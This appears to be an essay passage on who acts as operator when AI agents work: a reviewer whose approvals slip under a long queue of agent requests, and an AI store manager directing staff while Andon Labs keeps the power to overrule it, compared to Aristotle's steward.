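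Gita is plainly the operator in the morning, when she writes instructions for her three agents. Her role is less clear in the afternoon, when she reviews their work. Nobody makes her review a particular request, but the agents' output determines how many are waiting. She can always reject a change, but when the queue is long, each rejection adds to the delay, and she may approve work that she would have sent back in a quieter week. Her company could reduce this pressure by limiting how many requests its agents may open.

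At Andon Market, Luna was closer to being an operator than the warehouse software is. It set the employees' shifts and many of their goals, and it could correct them, as when it told an employee who had left the shop to turn around. To an employee, Luna was using people to run a shop. But Andon Labs had set the goal of profit and could overrule any of Luna's decisions, so Luna was also an instrument.

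A human store manager is in the same double position, as was Aristotle's steward, who took orders from the master and gave orders to the slaves. The comparison also suggests that the people at Andon Labs would have to keep checking on the store to remain the operator. A master who never left his philosophy to look at the household would still have owned it, but he would have struggled to correct what the steward did.
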